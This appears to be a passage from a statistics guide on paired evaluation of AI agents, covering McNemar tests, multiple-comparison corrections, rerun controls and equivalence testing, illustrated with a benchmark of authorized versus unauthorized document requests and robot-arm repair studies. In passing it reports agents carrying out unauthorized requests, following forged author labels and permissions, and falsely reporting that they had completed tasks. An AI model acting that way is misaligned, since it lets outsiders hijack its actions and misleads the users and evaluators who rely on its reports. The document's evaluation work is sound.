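The benchmark tests whether an agent carries out authorized requests and refuses the rest. In one example, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should comply if a verified colleague wrote the memo and refuse if an outsider did. These two versions form a scenario pair, and the agent runs once on each. It passes only if it acts on the authorized version and not on the other, so an agent that always refuses scores zero. Each scenario pair therefore counts as one task, and its outcome in each arm combines two runs.

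The tasks fall into three families of 45. In the confused-deputy family, the user may lack permission for the action. In the source-label family, the author of a document may be unverified. In the scope-check family, a verified colleague's document may contain a request that the session does not permit. In the baseline arm, the agent gets no information about authorization. Three perturbed arms add a label naming each document's author (SOURCE), a list of permitted actions (SCOPES), or both (FULL).

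Ten models, three families and three perturbed arms give 90 comparisons of 45 tasks each. The team ran three exact McNemar tests on each comparison, one on the combined outcome, one on the authorized half alone and one on the unauthorized half alone, for a total of 270.

The main effects are large. SOURCE raised the average pass rate on source-label tasks from 6.2% to 49.6%. SCOPES raised it from 4.9% to 51.8% on confused-deputy tasks and from 6.2% to 50.2% on scope-check tasks. Each of these three effects was significant for nine of the ten models. The low baseline rates are themselves due to chance, because without the added information the two halves look identical to the model. Individual comparisons varied widely:

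| Model | Family | Added | Broken | Rescued | Net effect (points) | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | Confused deputy | SCOPES | 0 | 30 | +66.7 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| GPT-5.4 | Scope check | SCOPES | 3 | 15 | +26.7 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 | Source label | SCOPES | 1 | 8 | +15.6 | 0.039 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Scope check | SCOPES | 4 | 12 | +17.8 | 0.077 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | Confused deputy | SOURCE | 7 | 8 | +2.2 | 1.00 |
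| Sonnet 4.6 | Scope check | SOURCE | 0 | 2 | +4.4 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Confused deputy | SOURCE | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | none |

### How few flips can be significant

If all $n$ discordant pairs go the same way, the exact two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^n$, and no other split gives a smaller one. This is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so a comparison with five or fewer discordant pairs cannot be significant at the 5% level. On the combined outcome, 20 of the 90 comparisons have five or fewer. The mid-p-value for a 5 to 0 split is 0.031, so a mid-p test can reach significance with five discordant pairs instead of six.

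A small number of flips is evidence that the effect is small, so *SudoBench* is too pessimistic in calling these comparisons "statistically uninformative". Two flips in 45 tasks rule out a flip rate above 13% (one-sided 95% bound), and the net effect can't be larger than the flip rate. The paper reports that SOURCE had no significant effect on the two families where the document's author makes no difference to the right answer. In 15 of those 20 comparisons, no split of the flips could have been significant, so the p-values provide almost no evidence about the effect. The bound on the flip rate is better evidence because it excludes anything close to the 43-point gain on source-label tasks.

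Bootstrap intervals can mislead in the other direction. On the authorized half of the confused-deputy tasks, FULL broke five tasks for Qwen 3.6 Plus and rescued none. The exact p is 0.062, but the bootstrap interval runs from −20.0 to −2.2 points and excludes zero. The data contain no rescued task, so no resample can contain one, and the interval cannot extend above zero. It touches zero only if more than 2.5% of the resamples miss every broken task, and with five broken tasks only 0.5% do. Even four flips in one direction exclude zero, although the exact p is then 0.125. For Gemini's comparison with no flips, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the effect were known exactly. Bonett and Price's adjusted interval runs from −5.9 to +5.9 points for that comparison, and from −1.4 to +18.4 for a 4 to 0 split.

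Such disagreements also occur with more data. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether a medical model diagnosed more often when it could choose which extra fact to see. The rate rose by 10.5 points, with a bootstrap interval from 1.0 to 20.0 and an exact p of 0.052, and they called the effect inconclusive. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) resolves such disagreements by requiring both a 95% interval that excludes zero and a significant exact test.

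### Zero counts, tiny denominators and infinite ratios

SCOPES broke none of the 45 confused-deputy tasks for GLM 5.1. If the true rate of breaking is $r$, the chance of seeing no break in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest rate that the data still allow:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 45 tasks, this is 6.4%. For a quick estimate, $3/n$ gives 6.7%.

*SudoBench* used the same bound in a smaller experiment that planted forged author labels and forged permissions in documents. Six models never followed a forgery in 15 runs of each type, which still allows a true rate of up to 18.1% for each type. Combining the two types would lower the bound to 9.5%, but only if a model is equally vulnerable to both, which is doubtful because DeepSeek V3.2 followed two of the forged labels and nine of the forged permissions. It would also be unfair to pool the six models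 and claim zero failures in 180 runs, because they were singled out only for having no failures.

A task can break only if it passed in the baseline arm, and on average about two of the 45 confused-deputy tasks did. For a company that wants to know whether its working tasks will keep working, the relevant result may therefore be zero breaks out of two, which raises the upper bound on the break rate from 6.4% to 78%. Any break rate should be reported with its denominator. Estimating this one requires a different set of tasks, on which the baseline agent often succeeds.

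Ratios of rescued to broken pairs are even less stable. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested how prompt wording affects whether models accept false passages. When told to give the passage priority, Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false answer on 54 of 902 questions and away from it on none. The ratio of these two counts is infinite, and its 95% interval starts at about 14. For a 5 to 0 split, the interval would start at 0.9, so breaks could still be as common as rescues.

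A common fix, which *SudoBench* uses, is to add 0.5 to the counts of rescued and broken pairs before taking their ratio. With no broken pairs, the ratio is always one more than twice the number of rescued pairs, so GLM's 30 flips give 61 and Sonnet's two flips give 5. Sonnet's ratio comes from only two tasks, but it can look like a strong effect. The net effect in points, reported with an interval, is much harder to misread.

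### Correcting for 270 tests

At a 5% threshold, 270 tests of perturbations that have no effect could produce up to 13.5 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of at least one false alarm, called the familywise error rate, below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the corrected threshold is 0.05/270, or about 0.000185. If all flips are in the same direction, a test needs at least 14 to meet this threshold, because 13 give a p-value of 0.00024.

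*SudoBench* reports its tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. It treats each test as a separate diagnostic and bases its main claims on patterns that recur across many comparisons, which a few false positives would not change. As a check, it applies a Bonferroni correction to the 90 tests on the combined outcome. Of the 63 that were significant at 5%, 51 remained significant, including all 18 in the confused-deputy family.

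Other corrections lose less power. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/90, the next with 0.05/89, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It controls the familywise error rate at the same level as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It would reject 52 of the 90 hypotheses here.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/90$, then rejects the hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values. On the same comparisons, it would reject 61. An evaluator can accept a few false alarms when following up every flagged comparison, but needs the familywise guarantee to publish a single flagged comparison as a finding.

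Sparse comparisons make all of these methods conservative, for the same reason they make a single exact test conservative. If the perturbation has no effect, a comparison with seven discordant pairs gives a false positive only 1.6% of the time at a 5% threshold and never at a Bonferroni threshold, yet Bonferroni still allots it a share of the allowed error rate. Heller and Gur (2011), in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests*, explain that Benjamini–Hochberg has the same problem, which persists as the number of tests grows.

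One remedy, Tarone's procedure, removes tests that could not reach the corrected threshold however their discordant pairs split. *Higher-order genetic interaction discovery with network-based biological priors* describes it as an improved Bonferroni correction for searches over many genetic patterns. In *SudoBench*, 26 of the 90 comparisons have fewer than 12 discordant pairs, too few to reach the threshold. Removing them leaves 64 comparisons to correct for, which raises the threshold from 0.00056 to 0.00078. No p-value lies between the two thresholds, so the number of significant comparisons stays at 51.

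Another remedy is to use mid-p values in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Heller and Gur applied this to ten small medical studies at a false discovery rate of 10% and rejected seven hypotheses instead of five. On *SudoBench*, it would reject all 63. The R package *DiscreteFDR* (Durand, Junge and colleagues, 2019) implements methods that use the exact set of p-values each test can produce. For McNemar's test, that set depends only on the number of discordant pairs.

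The tests in *SudoBench* are also correlated because all three perturbed arms share the same baseline runs. A model that was unlucky in the baseline will seem to improve in every arm. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid but are stricter than necessary. For experiments with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which uses resampling to account for the correlations.

A multiple-testing correction controls false positives only among the comparisons it counts. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 25 McNemar tests, but it includes only pairs of configurations whose accuracies differ by at least the width of a confidence interval. This makes the correction too lenient, not conservative as the paper presents it, because the same data are used to choose the comparisons and to test them. The correction should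 count every pair that the evaluator could have chosen. Most of the p-values are far below 0.001, so this probably changed little, but the same rule applied to 45 tasks would produce many false positives.

### More than two outcomes

With the SOURCE label, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 14 more authorized requests on scope-check tasks and dropped none that it had carried out without the label, but it also carried out 12 more unauthorized ones. The label identified the document's writer as a verified colleague, which was true in both the authorized and unauthorized halves. Sonnet probably went from doing neither action to doing both on about a dozen tasks. Both patterns count as failures, so the combined outcome showed only two flips, which understates SOURCE's effect.

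A pass-or-fail table cannot distinguish these failures, so *SudoBench* also reports four outcomes. Across all models and families, adding both kinds of information raised passes from 5.8% to 49.3% and reduced "executed both" from 55.2% to 13.6%, while "neither executed" stayed at about 35%. The added information stopped many unauthorized actions without making models more likely to carry out authorized ones.

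Lai and Huang similarly track how each response changed. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to verify passages made it stop adopting the false answer on 247 questions. It gave the correct answer on only four of them and declined to answer the other 243.

An evaluator can cross-classify pairs by any number of outcomes. This invented version of the running example keeps the 12 broken and 5 rescued pairs but replaces pass and fail with five outcomes. Rows are baseline outcomes and columns are perturbed outcomes.

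| | Success | Wrong action | Refusal | Crash | Timeout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 62 |
| Wrong action | 3 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Crash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Timeout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 55 | 16 | 23 | 0 | 6 | 100 |

McNemar's test on successes still gives p = 0.14. But refusals rose from 7 to 23, and the agent took wrong actions less often.

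Bowker's test of symmetry extends McNemar's test to such tables. It asks whether each transition is as common as its reverse. With $n_{ij}$ for the number of pairs that went from outcome $i$ to outcome $j$, the statistic is

$$B = \sum_{i<j} \frac{(n_{ij}-n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij}+n_{ji}}.$$

Success to refusal (9 against 1) contributes 6.4, and wrong action to refusal (8 against 1) contributes 5.4. The total is $B$ = 15.0. In a large sample, $B$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each of the ten pairs of outcomes, which gives p = 0.13. But three of the ten pairs have no transitions in either direction, so their terms are 0/0. If the evaluator drops them and uses seven degrees of freedom, p falls to 0.035, but the conclusion should not depend on whether those pairs are dropped.

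A permutation test like the one Kübler and colleagues used for repeated runs avoids the chi-squared approximation. The evaluator randomly swaps the labels of the two arms within each pair, as Jarmak describes, and counts how often the recalculated $B$ is at least 15.0. For this table, the exact p-value is 0.007. The chi-squared approximation is far off mainly because three transitions occurred once each and never in reverse. Each adds exactly 1 to $B$ whichever way it went, so it provides no evidence, but the approximation is calculated as if that contribution could vary.

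The Stuart–Maxwell test asks a narrower question, which is whether each outcome is equally common in both arms. It starts from the differences between row and column totals, which are 7, 8, −16, 1 and 0 in the table. These always sum to zero, so one is redundant and the test drops it. With the rest in a vector $d$, the statistic is

$$Q = d^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} d,$$

where $V$ is the estimated covariance matrix of $d$ if the totals are equal in expectation. Its diagonal entries are the row total plus the column total minus twice the number that stayed put, and its other entries are $-(n_{ij}+n_{ji})$. Here $Q = 14.2$ with four degrees of freedom, so p = 0.007. With two outcomes, both $Q$ and $B$ reduce to McNemar's chi-squared statistic.

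The two tests can disagree completely. If ten tasks went from success to wrong action, ten from wrong action to refusal and ten from refusal to success, the totals would not change and $Q$ would be zero, but $B$ would be 30. The Stuart–Maxwell test is better for testing whether an agent now refuses more often, and Bowker's for testing whether anything changed at all.

Yang and Wu used Stuart–Maxwell tests with Holm's correction to compare how three models choose between diagnosing, asking for more information and deferring to a clinician. Every pair of models differed (p < 10⁻¹⁰), but the tests treat the 200 patient states as independent even though they come from only 50 cases.

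Neither test shows which outcome changed. To find out, the evaluator can collapse the table to one outcome against the rest. In the invented example, 18 pairs became refusals and two stopped being refusals, which gives an exact p of 0.0004. If the evaluator tests all five outcomes this way, Holm's correction would raise this p-value to 0.002.

Merging rare outcomes is often sensible. Combining crashes and timeouts into "no result" removes every empty pair from the table and lowers the chi-squared p-value of Bowker's test from 0.13 to 0.042. But merging refusals with wrong actions would hide the main finding. Because merging can change the test's conclusion in either direction, the evaluator should decide which outcomes to merge before seeing the results, and merge those that have the same consequences for the user. When the sparse cells come from many similar groups of tasks, a hierarchical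 model can instead use data from all the groups to improve the estimates for each one.

### Runs that crash in one arm

Some runs end without a clear outcome. In *SudoBench*, a run that reaches the five-turn limit without the requested action counts as a failure if the request was authorized and a pass if it was not. With both kinds of information, 15% of the failures on authorized requests ended this way, and excluding them would raise the completion rate from 62.9% to 66.7%. On unauthorized requests, an agent that runs out of turns gets the same credit as one that refuses because the request is unauthorized. An agent that falsely reports having done what the user asked also gets this credit, and the team found a number of such cases.

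Crashes cause the most trouble when one arm has more of them. Suppose that four of the 12 broken pairs in the original running example broke because the perturbed run crashed. If the evaluator drops those pairs, 8 broken and 5 rescued remain out of 96, so the net effect shrinks from −7.0 to −3.1 points and p rises from 0.14 to 0.58. If the perturbation caused the crashes, for example by making the agent write so much that it overflowed its context window, dropping those pairs understates the harm.

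A crash that the agent caused is therefore an outcome and should stay in the table. Rerunning after an infrastructure crash is reasonable if both arms use the same rule and the same maximum number of retries. The *SudoBench* program retries after rate limits and server errors. Restarting whole agent runs needs more care than repeating a single request, because an arm that crashes more often gets more reruns, and a longer prompt may trigger more rate limits.

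When the cause of a crash is unclear, the evaluator can calculate the result with the crashed runs counted as passes and again with them counted as failures. If all four crashed runs would have passed, the net effect is −3 points, and if all would have failed, it is −7. In one comparison, Lai and Huang lost two of 1,827 questions to missing labels, which could have changed a result by at most about 0.1 points. With 45 tasks, two missing pairs could change it by more than four points.

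Unusual behavior may deserve its own outcome category. Yang and Wu found that one model, Qwen, asked for more information in half of the cases where the patient's record already gave it complete information. They kept these requests as a separate outcome. Recoding them as diagnoses or deferrals would have hidden the problem.

### Many exploratory tests or one planned contrast

Lai and Huang named one primary test, labeled all others exploratory, and did not correct for multiple testing. In the primary test, asking o4-mini to verify a passage made it adopt 251 false answers that it had not adopted before and abandon only five. The primary label is meaningful only if they chose the test before seeing the results. That could be doubted, because o4-mini was the only one of six models whose adoption of false answers rose on these questions, but the timing hardly matters here. The p-value is about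 10⁻⁶⁷, so the result would remain significant after any correction.

The number of tests matters more when data are sparse. If 20 pairs are discordant, a single planned test rejects at a split of 15 to 5, whereas a Bonferroni correction over 270 tests requires 19 to 1. An evaluator who cares mainly about one effect therefore loses a lot of power by running all 270 tests. Adding tasks also increases power, but it costs more.

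A planned analysis can include more than one test. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* fixed its outcomes, detection rule and equivalence margin of ±5 points before the main runs, then applied Holm's correction within each outcome. The plan was recorded in the project's own version control, not a public registry, which makes it harder for outsiders to check. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 25 of its 85 headline comparisons survive Holm's correction, so readers can see which claims depend on uncorrected tests.

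*SudoBench*'s argument for omitting a correction holds for the main effects, which are large, recur across models, and also appear on 45 new tasks set in a hospital. Without the hospital tasks, agreement among the ten models would be weaker evidence, because every model faced the same 45 tasks in each family.

The argument is weaker for a smaller claim in the same paper, that on source-label tasks FULL does worse than SOURCE alone for six of the ten models. Two models did better with FULL and two tied. If each model that differed were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur 29% of the time. The largest gap, 15.6 points, is a net difference of seven tasks and the most extreme of ten results. The team tried three prompt changes on two of the affected models, and none consistently closed the gap, as one would expect if much of it was noise. Repeating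 both arms several times on the same tasks would test this more directly.

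## A robot policy rerun with nothing changed: how many flips occur anyway

The language model that Kübler and colleagues compressed flipped only 1.3% of its answers on a plain rerun. Systems that act over many steps can be much less repeatable. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a repair for a simulated robot arm and also reran the baseline with nothing changed.

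The robot arm runs on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model is called a policy. Its weights are frozen, so they don't change during the experiment. The arm sometimes stalls, hovering or repeating a motion without finishing the task. In the perturbed condition, when a monitor detects a stall, a small neural network controls the arm for 40 steps before the policy resumes control.

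### 3,888 pairs and a plain rerun

The policy had four jobs: hitting a block with a hammer, rotating a QR code, placing one object to the left of another, and placing one object to the right of another. Each job had 324 scenes, and each scene is a task in the sense used so far. Sheng and colleagues ran three pairs per scene, which gives 972 pairs per job and 3,888 in total.

The seed fixed the scene but not the policy's random sampling. Across three baseline runs with identical seeds, outcomes differed in 60% of the hammer scenes and in 39% to 51% of the scenes for the other jobs. When the team also seeded the sampling, three repeats of 100 hammer scenes gave identical outcomes, so the differences came entirely from the policy's sampling. The team left the sampling unseeded in the main experiment because a deployed policy is random too.

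When three runs of a scene disagree, they split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs differ. Disagreement in 60% of scenes therefore means that a single rerun flips the outcome 40% of the time (two-thirds of 60%). The table gives the results, with the flip rate for a plain rerun in brackets.

| Job | Baseline success | Failures rescued | Successes broken | Flip rate | Net effect in points (95% interval) |
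|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 54.0% | 63.5% (43.2%) | 29.1% (36.8%) | 45.0% (39.7%) | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) |
| QR code | 60.8% | 40.7% (43.3%) | 25.2% (27.9%) | 31.3% (33.9%) | +0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) |
| Place left | 38.3% | 22.5% (20.8%) | 30.4% (33.6%) | 25.5% (25.7%) | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) |
| Place right | 34.0% | 21.5% (21.5%) | 44.2% (41.8%) | 29.2% (28.4%) | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) |

The repair helped with the hammer job, and the team detected no effect on the other three. On the QR code job, 41% of the failed runs succeeded with the repair, and 43% succeeded when the team reran the policy unchanged. Without the rerun control, the repair would have looked like a partial success on that job.

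### Rescue rate, breakage rate and net effect

Let $b$ be the baseline success rate, $\rho$ the share of baseline failures that the perturbed run rescues, and $\beta$ the share of baseline successes that it breaks. Rescued pairs then make up $\rho(1-b)$ of all pairs and broken pairs make up $\beta b$, so

$$\text{net effect} = \rho(1-b) - \beta b.$$

On the hammer job, the repair turned 284 of 447 failures into successes and 153 of 525 successes into failures. The success rate therefore rose by 0.635 × 0.460 − 0.291 × 0.540 = 0.292 − 0.157 = 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points.

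In the rerun control, the two runs are interchangeable, so rescues and breaks are equally likely. If each pair of baseline runs counts once in each order, they balance exactly. For the hammer job, 0.432 × 0.460 and 0.368 × 0.540 both come to 0.199. Writing $\rho_0$ and $\beta_0$ for the rerun rates, $\rho_0(1-b) - \beta_0 b = 0$, and subtracting this from the first equation gives

$$\text{net effect} = (\rho-\rho_0)(1-b) - (\beta-\beta_0)b.$$

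Subtracting the rerun control therefore cannot change the net effect, only how much of it comes from rescues and how much from breakages. The hammer rescue rate is 20.4 points above the rerun rescue rate, and the hammer breakage rate is 7.6 points below the rerun breakage rate. The net effect is still 0.204 × 0.460 + 0.076 × 0.540 = 0.135. Before the subtraction, the repair appears to gain 29 points from rescues and lose 16 by spoiling good runs. After it, about 9 points come from extra rescues and 4 from breaking fewer good runs than a rerun would.

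Sheng and colleagues built a filter to block unnecessary repairs, but it added only 0.8 points, even with the best threshold, chosen after seeing the results. The raw breakage rate of 29% makes such a filter look more useful than it was.

With one rerun per task, the control's own net effect will differ slightly from zero. The perturbation's net effect and the control's are both measured against the first baseline, so subtracting the control's effect cancels that baseline and leaves the perturbed result minus the second baseline. Averaging the two baselines instead uses both and reduces run noise.

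Based on the rerun control, a much simpler repair would also help. If the system could recognize a failed hammer run, reset the scene and try once more, it would gain 0.432 × 0.460, or 19.9 points, which is more than the 13.5 points from the learned repair. The robot had neither a failure signal nor a way to reset the objects, but a coding agent with a test suite may have both.

### How many extra flips an effect produces

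A rerun can flip many tasks while barely changing the success rate. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) tested web agents on 224 tasks and found that rerunning a condition changed the outcome of 12.1% to 14.3% of tasks but moved the success rate by only 0.9 to 2.2 points. Chance explains the small net change, since about 30 flips that are equally likely to go either way typically leave an imbalance of five or six tasks, or about 2.4 points.

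Subtracting the rerun flip rate from the perturbed flip rate does not give the share of tasks affected by the perturbation. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows what the difference does measure, using clinical agents and changes to the patient's demographic description.

For a task with success probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, two independent baseline runs disagree with probability $D_{00} = 2p_0(1-p_0)$, and two perturbed runs disagree with probability $D_{11} = 2p_1(1-p_1)$. The average of the two is the run-noise part of $D_{01}$, the chance that a baseline run and a perturbed run disagree. The rest, as in the analysis of McNemar's test, is the squared effect:

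$$D_{01} - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{00} + D_{11}) = (p_1 - p_0)^2.$$

The mean squared effect on a task equals the disagreement between arms minus the average disagreement within each arm, with both disagreements averaged over tasks. This requires independent runs, so it fails if the two arms share a sampling seed.

Small effects add almost no flips because the effect is squared. A 10-point change in a task's success probability raises its flip rate by one point, and a 30-point change raises it by nine. A flip rate no higher than the rerun rate is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation did nothing.

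The identity needs reruns in both arms. If only the baseline is rerun, the difference $D_{01} - D_{00}$ equals $(p_1-p_0)(1-2p_0)$, which can be negative. Suppose a perturbation raises a task's success probability from 0.7 to 0.9. Two baseline runs disagree 42% of the time, but a baseline run and a perturbed run disagree only 34% of the time, so a real improvement reduces the number of flips. Two perturbed runs disagree 18% of the time, so the average disagreement within arms is 30%. The disagreement between arms exceeds this average by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 change in success probability.

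For the same reason, the gap between 45.0% and 39.7% in the hammer job does not measure the repair's mean squared effect. The repair may have changed how consistent the robot was as well as making it more successful.

Run noise can differ greatly between arms. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), which tests how agents recover from tool faults, reran two arms under rate limits. Repeat runs disagreed in 2 of 36 pairs for one arm and in 14 of 36 for the other. An evaluator who reran only the steadier arm would expect 6% of pairs to flip by chance, but the average across both arms is 22%.

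Evaluators sometimes save money by assuming that both arms are equally noisy. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, ran each baseline three times and applied its noise estimate to perturbed arms they had run only once. They checked the assumption on nine perturbed arms that they did repeat, and eight showed no detectable increase in noise. This check is weak because, with about three runs per arm, a standard test of two variances would detect a difference only if one arm's standard deviation were more than four times the other's.

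The identity extends to outcomes other than pass and fail if its right-hand side becomes half the sum of the squared changes in the outcome probabilities. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed a model's output back to it for 30 steps and sorted the final texts into clusters. Two undisturbed runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. With injected text, the figure rose to about 67%, and Kaplanski reports the difference, 32 points, as the net effect. This subtraction does not give the share of runs that the injection redirected.

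A rerun control also needs enough tasks. If $k$ of $R$ runs of a task pass, the share of discordant pairs among them is

$$\frac{k(R-k)}{R(R-1)/2},$$

which is an unbiased estimate of $2p(1-p)$. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran their main model ten times on each of 16 patient cases, recording six yes-or-no decisions per case, and found that 8.7% of pairs disagreed. An earlier attempt with four cases had given 13.6% and a different ranking of the decisions by noise. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 never varied, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of the unstable ones happen to be in the sample. More reruns of the same few cases would not fix this.

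### Perturbing only tasks that the baseline passed

*MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, reports a "Conditional Robustness" score to test whether a perturbation breaks tasks that the agent can do. The score is the share of baseline successes that survive the perturbation, or $1-\beta$. On the hammer task, a rerun with nothing changed would score 63%.

The problem is that a single pass does not show that the agent can do a task reliably. Suppose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that a random task passes is 1/2, and the chance that it passes and then fails is

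$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{6}.$$

One third of the tasks that passed once will therefore fail on a plain rerun. The rerun breakage rates for the four robot jobs, 28% to 42%, are close to this. Requiring $k$ passes in a row lowers the failure rate to $1/(k+2)$, so with this spread, reaching 10% takes eight passes.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller on eight layouts that the model had solved without perturbation, with one run per layout in each condition. With mirrored camera images, it solved six of the eight. If each layout had a one-third chance of failing on an unchanged rerun, the expected score would be 5.3 even if the perturbation had no effect. The lowest score in any condition was three, and under the same assumption a score of three or fewer would occur 9% of the time. The actual failure rate may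 be lower, since the model solved all eight layouts with the images upside down, but measuring it would require reruns. Zhang and colleagues used these runs mainly to look for corrections within a run, and they caution that the test is too small to rank the perturbations by difficulty.

Some effects are too large for this selection to explain. The expected failure rate on a plain rerun of passed tasks is at most $1-b$, however much success probabilities vary across tasks, because the average of $p^2$ is at least the square of the average of $p$. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents start from another agent's flawed attempt instead of a clean repository. Gemini-3.8-Flash solved 72.2% of the tasks from a clean start, then failed 75.4% of those when it inherited the flawed work. On a plain rerun, it would be expected to fail at most about 28% of them. The paper's main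 comparison avoids the selection by using all the tasks, including those the agent had failed, and shows the success rate dropping from 72.2% to 20.0%.

Selecting tasks that the baseline failed causes the opposite error, because some would pass on a second try. More generally, selecting tasks by their earlier results makes those results look better or worse than a rerun will. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) moved one configuration of a coding agent under development to different hardware and reran 24 tasks, and the number solved fell from 17 to 14. Nguyen had chosen the tasks after seeing the earlier results, expected a fall for that reason, and did not attribute it to the hardware.

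The fix is to choose the tasks with one baseline run, then do new runs of both arms on those tasks. This makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to tasks of the selected kind.

### Three repeats in one McNemar table

The 972 hammer pairs come from 324 scenes, with three repeats of each. Sheng and colleagues report McNemar p-values for these pairs but warn that the p-values may be too small, because the test assumes that repeats of the same scene are independent.

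To see when this matters, let $\delta$ be the repair's effect on a scene and $\sigma^2$ the run-noise variance of one pair's difference. With $n$ scenes and $m$ pairs per scene, the variance of the estimated net effect for new scenes is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right).$$

Treating all $nm$ pairs as independent gives

$$\frac{1}{nm}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\delta) + \sigma^2\right)$$

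instead. The run-noise terms agree, but the second formula also divides $\operatorname{Var}(\delta)$ by $m$, as if each repeat had brought a new scene. If the repair affects every scene equally, this does no harm. If the agent never varies between runs, the standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. That is why five copies of the running example gave a p-value of 0.0002 instead of 0.14.

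The pooled standard error is too small for claims about new scenes, but not for claims about a fixed set of scenes with independent repeats.

The cluster bootstrap fixes the problem by resampling scenes instead of pairs. Sheng and colleagues drew 20,000 resamples, keeping each scene's three pairs together. A scene strongly affected by the repair enters or leaves the sample with all its repeats, so the interval reflects differences between scenes.

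Adjusted versions of McNemar's test do the same job with a formula. *clust.bin.pair*, a package for the statistics language R, includes four. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a study that compared answers from patients and their relatives, gives the formula for the version by Durkalski and colleagues. If $d_k$ is the average difference between the arms on task $k$, the statistic is

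$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}.$$

For the agent that never varies, 12 tasks have $d_k = -1$ and five have $d_k = +1$. The statistic is 49/17, or about 2.88, however many times the evaluator repeats the runs. The ordinary chi-squared version gives the same value for a single copy of the table.

In the hammer data, correcting for clustering hardly changed the interval. Treating the 972 pairs as independent gives 9.3 to 17.6 points, and the cluster bootstrap gives 9.4 to 17.7. The repair's effect probably varied little between scenes compared with the run-to-run noise.

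The error can be larger for the success rate of a single arm, because repeats of a task share its difficulty. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, found a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task in a pilot. With three runs per task, the variance of a success rate would be 1 + 2 × 0.48 = 1.96 times the value from a calculation that treats the runs as independent. Paired differences usually correlate less, because subtracting one arm from the other removes the shared difficulty.

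Paraphrases, like repeats, can produce clustered answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses six paraphrases for most of its questions and resamples whole questions because the answers to those paraphrases are correlated.

### When "no difference" counts as a result

Sheng and colleagues also tried a simple script that moves the arm back to where it was 120 steps earlier. On the place-left job, it changed success by −5.6 points, with an interval from −11.7 to +0.6 based on 324 pairs. The effect is not significant, but this does not show robustness because the interval includes a loss of almost 12 points. If non-significance counted as robustness, running fewer tasks would make robustness easier to claim, since small experiments produce wide intervals.

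Sheng and colleagues therefore fixed a margin of 5 points in advance and called two conditions equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lay entirely between −5 and +5. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level and requiring one to reject a difference of −5 or lower and the other to reject a difference of +5 or higher. The two procedures agree because a 90% interval leaves out 5% on each side.

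They used this rule to test whether the learned repair was better than the script. On the hammer job, the script gained 15.3 points when a timer triggered it, and the learned repair gained 13.5. The success rates with each repair differed by 0.7 points, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to +4.0, which meets the rule. But the two repairs had run in separate launches of the experiment, and when the team compared the gains over each launch's own baseline, the interval extended beyond 5 points. They therefore concluded only that they had detected no difference. A second round, run in a single launch, did not establish equivalence either. The learned repair may still be slightly better or worse than the script, but the results do not justify its extra complexity.

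The same margin can be applied to the three jobs on which the learned repair had no detectable effect. Converting their intervals to 90% gives roughly −2.4 to +3.6 points for the QR code and −3.7 to +2.0 for place right, so both would pass. For place left, the upper limit is almost exactly 5 points. The first two results therefore rule out a gain close to the 13.5 points seen with the hammer.

A change can meet the equivalence rule and still have an effect. In another comparison, replacing the stall monitor with a timer lowered the average over three jobs by 2.2 points, which met the rule even though the 90% interval excluded zero. An average within the margin can also hide a larger loss on one type of task. On the place-left job alone, the loss was 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.5 to −1.2.

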